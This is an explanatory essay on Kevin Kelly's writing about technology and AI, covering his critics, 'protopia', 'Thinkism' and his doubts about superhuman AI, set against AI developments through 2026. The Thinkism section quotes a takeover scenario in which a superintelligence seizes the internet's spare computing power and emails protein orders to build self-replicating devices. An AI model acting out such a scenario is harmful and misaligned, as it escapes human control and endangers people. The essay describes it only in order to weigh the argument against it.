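The second refuser was Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs and demanded that newspapers publish his manifesto against industrial society. Some of Kelly's friends advised him to leave Kaczynski out of the book, but he quoted the manifesto at length. In a passage that Overcoming Bias reprints, Kelly explains that he did so because its case for technology's autonomy was often more succinct than his own.

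In *The Unabomber Was Right*, the blog version of the chapter, Kelly accepts that technology is a single system from which nobody can remove only the bad parts, and that choices can become requirements, as happened with cars and vaccinations. He finds it hard to argue with Kaczynski's prediction that people will hand over decisions to machines in small steps until they can no longer switch the machines off.

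Kelly rejects the premise that technology takes away freedom. He argues that Kaczynski could choose when to hoe his potatoes but had few other choices. Kelly also points to the huge numbers of people who leave villages for cities because they expect more choices there, knowing they are giving up family and clean air. He treats this as proof that the gains exceed the losses.

Migration is good evidence that many people prefer city life to rural poverty, but much weaker evidence about technology as a whole, because Kelly has just conceded that people often cannot refuse it. If someone buys a car because they need it to get to work, the purchase is weak evidence that cars made them freer. Kelly considers the reply that the system has left people no real choice, but his main answer is that the system's critics can't describe an attractive alternative, which could be true even if they were right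 about the loss of freedom.

### What the critics said

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne reviewed the book for the *New York Times* in *Better all the time* (Coyne, 2010). He began by asking how an inanimate collection of inventions could want anything.

Kelly anticipated the objection that technology cannot literally want anything. He writes that "want does not mean thoughtful decisions" and that he does not believe the technium is conscious, at least so far. He uses "want" to mean a tendency, like a bacterium's drift towards food. In that sense the title is no stranger than saying that water wants to run downhill, so the objection fails. Even Evgeny Morozov, whose review *A Severe Maverick Complex* is far more hostile than Coyne's, grants this point and compares Kelly's usage to talk of what markets want.

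But Kelly does not always keep to his modest definition of "want" as a tendency. He says that anyone standing between a robot with a low battery and a power socket can "clearly feel its want", though the robot looks for sockets because its programmers told it to. He also suggests that the human mind may be the weakest influence on the technium, a claim about causes that his definition does not support. Coyne's more serious complaint is that Kelly leaves out economics, marketing and psychology, which are the usual explanations for why people make and buy things.

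Coyne also attacked the biology. Kelly holds that evolution tends towards complexity and that technology continues the trend. Coyne answers that the first organisms were simple, so almost any change would have made some of their descendants more complex. Much of life is still microbial, and fleas and tapeworms have become simpler. In *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), Coyne recalls Kelly replying "Well, they're wrong!" when the moderator at a public event told him that most biologists see no inherent direction in evolution.

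Coyne is right that this is a poor foundation, but wrong that the whole theory depends on it, because the argument from the toaster doesn't rely on biology. Coyne's counterexample is the wheel, which he says Eurasians had to bring to the Americas. This is also weaker than it looks, since people in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figurines, though they didn't use wheels for transport. Whether that counts for or against Kelly depends on what he means by the same invention. Coyne complains, with some justification, that Kelly claims only the "conceptual essence" of an invention is inevitable, which is too vague to disprove.

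Morozov's main objection is political. Kelly counts technology as good because it increases options, and Morozov asks whose options. Mobile payments gave corrupt policemen in Kenya the option of taking bribes in a form that is harder to trace. Morozov also objects that a category containing both Gandhi's civil disobedience and a military laser is too broad to help anyone decide about either. Both criticisms seem right, because counting options cannot settle whether to build a weapon or who should control it.

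Morozov is less fair when he says that Kelly would leave technology to itself, because Kelly writes that people should sometimes change its course. One of Morozov's examples also partly supports Kelly. Morozov argues that the QWERTY keyboard beat a better layout because it came first and typists had already learned it, which he sees as economics rather than natural selection. Researchers still dispute how much better the rival was. But one of the nine laws in *Out of Control* is that a lead reinforces itself, so Kelly could already explain QWERTY's success without claiming that technology has a cosmic direction. A Bookforum reviewer described the change between the two books by calling *Out of Control* theoretical and the later book "theological".

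### The Inevitable

Kelly applied the theory on a scale of decades in *The Inevitable* (2016), which became a bestseller. He describes twelve trends and names each with a verb, such as "sharing", "tracking" or "accessing" (using things without owning them). One chapter covers AI.

Kelly distinguishes the general form of a technology from the particular version that people end up with. He argues that the telephone was inevitable once people had electricity and wire, but the iPhone was not. A global network was also inevitable, but it could have been a public service instead of a commercial one, or national instead of international. He thinks people can't stop the general trend, so they should focus on the details, where laws and business decisions make a large difference.

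This is more useful than a claim that everything is fixed, but it makes his forecasts hard to test. The 1997 *Wired* story "Push!", for example, announced the end of the browser. Kelly could call that a detail and the spread of alerts and feeds the trend, and so count a failed forecast as a success. To avoid this, he would have to say beforehand which outcomes would prove him wrong. "Accessing" comes close to such a claim. It has held up well for music, where streaming has largely replaced buying, but less well for cars, which most drivers still own.

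### Protopia

Kelly's critics often call him a utopian. In May 2011 he replied on his blog, "I have not met a utopia I would even want to live in", and offered the word "protopia" for what he expected instead (Eklof, 2024, *Protopia*). In a passage from that time, reprinted by the P2P Foundation as *Slouching towards Protopia*, he described a state only a little better than yesterday's, with as many new problems as new benefits.

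Kelly first set out the idea fully in a July 2026 essay, which describes a world that improves by perhaps one or two per cent a year. Every invention solves one problem and causes others, as ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food to obesity, so the problems never run out. But the range of choices grows. Three hundred years ago most people could only be farmers or farmers' wives, and today they can be chefs, mathematicians or web designers. He argues that a utopia would be dull, and also impossible, because problems drive improvement. Dystopias are easier to imagine because there are many more ways to break a thing than to make it work.

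Kelly's argument depends mostly on compounding. At one per cent a year, a quantity doubles in about 70 years and grows roughly twentyfold in 300. At two per cent, it doubles in 35 years and grows about 380-fold in 300. Kelly does not say what he is measuring. He also moves between a yearly improvement of one per cent and a world that is 51 per cent good and 49 per cent bad. These are different quantities, because a world could stay 51 per cent good without improving. His case is stronger for the separate measures he mentions, such as health, literacy and length of life, which have risen greatly over three centuries.

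The essay also adds a condition missing from his 2019 prompts for the Long Now Foundation, where he wrote that small gains could overcome even large disasters. Kelly now says that protopia works only if those gains compound without interruption, and he accepts that an asteroid or a nuclear world war could set civilization back by ages. He therefore wants institutions that track asteroids and monitor nuclear weapons, and he grants that dystopian stories help show what such institutions must prevent.

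## How he came to write about AI, and what he has said

Around 2002, Kelly went to a small party for Google, which then offered only search. He asked Larry Page, one of the founders, why anyone would start another search company and give the service away. "Oh, we're really making an AI," Page replied. Kelly told the story in *Wired* in 2014, in a passage that Afflictor's *Oh, We're Really Making An AI* reprints. By then Google had bought 14 AI and robotics companies, and Kelly had concluded that it was using search to improve its AI, rather than using AI to improve search.

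The newspaper that ran Kelly's *Unto us the Machine is born* (2005) summarized it as a prediction that by 2015 a globe-spanning artificial consciousness would end the internet as people knew it. That didn't happen, but Kelly kept the underlying idea that a mind might emerge from a great many connected computers without anyone designing it. This idea fits the argument of *Out of Control*.

### "Thinkism"

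In late 2008, Kelly criticized a different forecast, the Singularity. This is a supposed point at which self-improving machines make progress too fast for people to foresee what follows. In *Thinkism*, on The Technium, he argued that this expectation confuses intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without slow work in the physical world.

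He first conceded that he saw nothing in the universe or the human mind that would stop people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and that a smarter one was probably possible too. He thought the smarter machine might well arrive before 2045, and that Google would most likely make it.

Kelly then imagined that the machine appears on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day. He contrasted this with a scenario he quoted from believers, in which the machine takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to laboratories that make proteins on request, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a tiny device that can build more advanced ones.

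His main example against this was cell biology. Nobody can find out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and even a faster thinker would have to wait the days, months or years a living cell takes to show a result. His other example was particle physics. He wrote that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer models would help, but researchers would have to check them against the real processes, which run at their own pace.

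The cell example is the better of the two, because physicists sometimes learn new things from old data, as Einstein did when he worked out special relativity while employed at a patent office. Kelly also made his argument easier by asking about the next day. He accepted that a very smart AI would speed up science but did not say by how much, so a century of discoveries made in ten years would be compatible with everything in the essay.

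*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply from a blogger who expected superhuman AI to matter a great deal, focuses on that gap. It proposes that an AI could run each experiment faster and more efficiently, run many at once and choose the most informative ones. One robotic system already tested 1,536 chemical compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It adds that sometimes what is missing is an idea. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows they never made one.

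*Think Twice* answers Kelly only in part. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of research, each with three months of thinking and nine months of experiment, so that it takes ten years. A machine that thought instantly would cut that to seven and a half years. If it also chose its experiments so well that five rounds were enough, the project would take less than four. *Think Twice* is therefore right that intelligence can save much more than thinking time. But extra laboratories cannot shorten an experiment that has to last nine months, such as one that follows mice as they age. The reply's suggestion that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds goes far beyond what the reply's examples support.

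The two sides also disagree about simulation. In 2017 Kelly argued that a model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a complete simulation of a human body would run slower than the body. That is probably true, but scientists rarely need a complete simulation. *Think Twice* gives the example of bridges, which engineers now design by routine calculation from known physical laws. It is still unclear how much of biology will become like that. Kelly has not changed his mind. He reposted *Thinkism* unchanged on the Substack newsletter he began in August 2025, where a reader objected that experimenting on a good enough model is a form of thinking.

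### AI as a utility

Although Kelly doubted the Singularity, he expected AI to change almost everything. In *A New Kind of Mind*, his 2009 answer to Edge's question about what would change everything, he predicted that cheap AI would be hundreds of times more disruptive than electricity had been. People would use it on cancer and "intractable math problems", but the real disruption would come from putting a little intelligence into vending machines, shoes, tax returns and cars. This intelligence would not have to be superhuman, or even humanlike, to be disruptive, because it would be everywhere.

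Kelly expected this intelligence to grow out of the web. More users would teach it more, which would make it more useful and so attract more users. He thought a machine cut off from the web would be at a disadvantage. He was right that the web would provide the training material, since companies later trained their language models on enormous amounts of online text. But a few companies built those models deliberately in their own data centres, whereas Kelly had expected the intelligence to emerge from the web itself.

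In October 2014, Kelly's *Wired* article "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World" attributed AI's revival after decades of disappointment to cheap parallel computation, big data and better algorithms. *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Kelly, 2016) excerpts the chapter of *The Inevitable* in which he explains them again.

The computing power came from graphics chips made for video games. The units of a neural network all need to work at once, while an ordinary processor handled one thing at a time. Graphics chips suited the networks much better because they recalculate millions of pixels together. In 2009 Andrew Ng's team at Stanford realised that these chips could run neural networks, and found that a cluster of them could do in a day what had taken ordinary processors several weeks. The data came from decades of searches,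 web pages and stored files. For the algorithms, Kelly credited researchers who stacked networks in layers, so that one layer might pick out an eye and the next a pair of eyes, until the network recognised a face. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton found a way to make such stacks learn faster.

Kelly concluded that AI would keep improving as long as these trends continued, and he saw no reason why they would stop. That was a good forecast. He also predicted that AI would resemble a cloud computing service, "cheap, reliable, industrial-grade digital smartness", which customers would buy in whatever quantity they needed. He expected start-ups to add AI to existing products, which he first called "cognitizing" and then, in *The Inevitable*, "cognifying". Companies do now rent as much AI as they need over the internet, though it has not become "supremely boring", as he thought a utility would.

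Wladawsky-Berger (2014) shared Kelly's view and placed him firmly among those who see AI as a tool. A New York Times column that Business Standard reprinted as *Our machine masters* (2014) expressed more unease and raised the concern that software trained on the choices of crowds would lead everybody to choose the same things. Kelly took up that problem twelve years later.

### "The Myth of a Superhuman AI"

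Whenever Kelly gave a talk about AI, people asked whether it would become so much smarter than humans that it would take their jobs and resources and drive them extinct. In April 2017 he replied at length in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He attributed five assumptions to people who expected a takeover soon and answered each with what he called a heresy.

| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
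|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate. | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. |
| AI will be general-purpose, like the human mind. | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either. |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon. | Cost will limit the copying of human thought in other materials. |
| Intelligence can expand without limit. | No dimension of intelligence is infinite. |
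| Exploding intelligence can solve most major problems. | Intelligence is only one factor in progress. |

In much of the essay, Kelly argued against ranking intelligence on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call it smarter than a human. He thought minds were bundles of different abilities and that engineers always face trade-offs between them, so a machine that did everything would do nothing as well as a specialized one. He pointed out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He therefore expected hundreds of new kinds of mind, which he called "artificial aliens", and thought they would be valuable mainly for their strangeness.

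A writer who doesn't usually like Kelly's futurism responded warmly in The New Atlantis, agreeing that intelligence is not a single, bounded thing.

The argument is hard to reconcile with what Kelly wrote in 2008, when he called a smarter-than-human machine probably possible. In the 2017 essay he said the phrase had no meaning, and he did not explain the change. The essay also lists possible minds, including one that could create "a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind". The Singularity requires such a mind, and the word "greater" implies the kind of ranking that Kelly had just rejected.

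His point about limits is also weak. Speed is finite, as he notes, but light travels more than 20 million times faster than any sprinter. Nobody can work out how far above people the limit on intelligence is just from knowing that there is one. Kelly asked why the limit couldn't be at the human level, but gave no evidence that it was.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made the most damaging reply to Kelly. It argues that all five of his counterclaims could be true and a machine could still outperform people, without thinking like a human or having unlimited powers. The post compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is better than the post's writer at all three, so "better at center field" has a clear meaning even though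 the job has many dimensions.

This refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It doesn't show that anyone will build a machine that is better at everything, and Kelly's argument from trade-offs is a reason to doubt that anyone will. A reader commented below the post that people know which skills a center fielder needs, but understand the parts of intelligence much less well. But a machine would not have to be better at everything to be dangerous. Skill at planning, persuasion and writing software might be enough.

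Kelly admitted that he could be wrong. He put the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero" and compared it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern policy. Like people who worry about superhuman AI, he thought engineers should try to give machines values that match human ones.

### Image generators, jobs and time to adapt

Programs that turn a written description into a picture became popular in 2022, and Kelly wrote about them for *Wired* in "Picture Limitless Creativity at Your Fingertips". In *Why AI won't put artists out of work* (2022), a KERA radio interview about the article, he urged artists to embrace the programs. He saw them as partners that people had to coax into producing good work, which was becoming a skill. According to a summary by NAB Amplify, he also predicted that no human artist would lose their job because of the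 technology. A single counterexample would disprove that prediction, and he made no exception for artists who lost commissions they would otherwise have received.

He was nearly as confident about other work. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, which he wrote in November 2024 and posted on The Technium in 2025, he estimated that only several hundred people had lost their jobs to AI, most of them translators. Counting layoffs may miss most of the effect. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, though the researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

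Kelly's broader message in that memo was "We have time." He argued that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, because developers needed exponentially more data and computing power for each modest improvement in reasoning. He also argued that organisations would need five to ten years to absorb the AI that already existed, because they would have to rearrange their work around it, as factories once did for electric motors. In *Kevin Kelly points a new way forward into the Age of AI*, he told Leyden that a technology nobody had yet shown in a laboratory would probably not be widespread in 25 years, and that AI might speed up the process, "but not by much".

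He has also become more modest about how much anyone knows about intelligence. In Every's *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly*, he compared today's ideas about intelligence to Isaac Newton's mistaken ideas about electricity. He suspects that intelligence is a compound, like salt, whose elements nobody has identified. But if so little is known, he needs to give more support for his confident view that intelligence is growing slowly.

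### A swarm, a personal agent and the "rapture of the nerds"

Kelly wrote about AI repeatedly in 2026. In September he talked about the Singularity with the historian Nils Gilman, the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction. Gilman recounts in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) that Kelly argued people can recognise a singularity only afterwards. Language was one, in his view, but nobody noticed at the time that it was about to reorganise society. Every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off, so the AI singularity will always seem about to happen.

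He also found some truth in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". He said people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with nothing in between, and that as a protopian he believes in neither outcome. This describes some enthusiasts fairly, but not everyone who is worried. Gilman mentions Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the odds of extinction this decade above ten per cent. A person can hold that view and still think survival much more likely, and a belief isn't false just because it resembles a religious one.

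A month later, on 12 October, Kelly posted *Swarm Intelligence*, which describes the future he finds more likely than one giant AI. He imagined AI in fifty years as being like air, made up of countless small minds in cars, kitchens and offices. Some would be about as clever as an insect and others would be mathematical geniuses. He returned to the web mind of his 2009 essay and to ideas about emergence from *Out of Control*, but said more about what could go wrong. A swarm seizes up with too many connections and falls apart with too few, and sudden collapse would be a major danger. When the swarm caused harm, there might be no single owner to blame. People would have to manage it like a garden, with fences and constant attention, because they could not understand every part.

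In Kelly's swarm, no single machine takes over, but people could still lose control. He had found it hard to dispute Kaczynski's warning that people would gradually hand control to machines, and a world that runs on AI nobody notices would be well on the way to doing so. Progress could also be rapid with many minds. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) share his view that the best AI agents are often groups that divide up the work, but they expect those groups to produce the next "intelligence explosion".

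*Most Improbable Agent of You*, also from October, is about who will own AI. Kelly concedes that AI is now highly centralised, because the most reliable way to improve it is to make it bigger, and very few organisations can pay for that. He expects this to change. By his figures, the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, and with better chips the cost halves every six or seven. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between $1,000 and $7,000 in ten years. Kelly thinks people could then train an AI on their own lives and influences, which would help them become less like everyone else.

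The arithmetic is right if the trend lasts for a decade, but it doesn't show who will have the power. As Kelly admits, someone who trained a model at home would have AI that was ten years out of date. Large companies would benefit from the same savings and could spend them on a far stronger model.

### The claims against events up to December 2026

Mathematics tests Kelly's views in a field where thought needs no laboratory. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it was extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard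 problems, as Scott Aaronson (October 2026) described in *The Mathocalypse*. In December a paper by Anthropic's Claude settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

None of this contradicts "Thinkism", which was about discoveries that depend on the physical world. It does weaken the 2017 claim that a general-purpose machine cannot outperform specialists, because Fable, a general-purpose model, solved a problem that professional algebraists had failed to solve. Kelly now writes more loosely than he did then. In *Slop Style*, from November 2026, he admires AI music videos about scientific papers, which require a command of science, composing, lyrics, choreography and camera work, and calls making them "a job for a superhuman".

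His view that abilities come in uneven bundles has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks.

In 2017 Kelly argued that nobody could invent better minds by thought alone, since this too takes data and trial and error. He was right that experiments are needed, but they slow AI research much less than they slow biology, because they run on computers and an AI can carry them out itself without waiting for anything to grow. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But AI is not yet reliably good at experiments.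 When Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, the better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

Kelly's claim that only the inputs to AI grow exponentially has held up worst. In 2017 he looked for any measure of AI's output that doubled at regular intervals and found none. Kwa and colleagues reported one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The length of the software tasks that AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is the sort of evidence Kelly had asked for, although task length is not the same thing as intelligence. His own figure for falling computing needs also weakens the claim, because it means developers get more from each unit of input every year.

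Kelly's argument about cells still stands. The strongest evidence against it is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that in 2020 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and did in minutes what had often taken researchers months or years. But AlphaFold was trained on a public collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out by experiment, which is the slow work Kelly said nobody could skip. Drug trials can also still be slow, since finding out whether a drug helps people live five years longer takes at least five years.

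So far, his forecast of slow adoption has held too. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. An average this broad could hide large gains in a few trades, such as programming, but it shows no sign yet of the sudden leap that Kelly has argued against since 2008.
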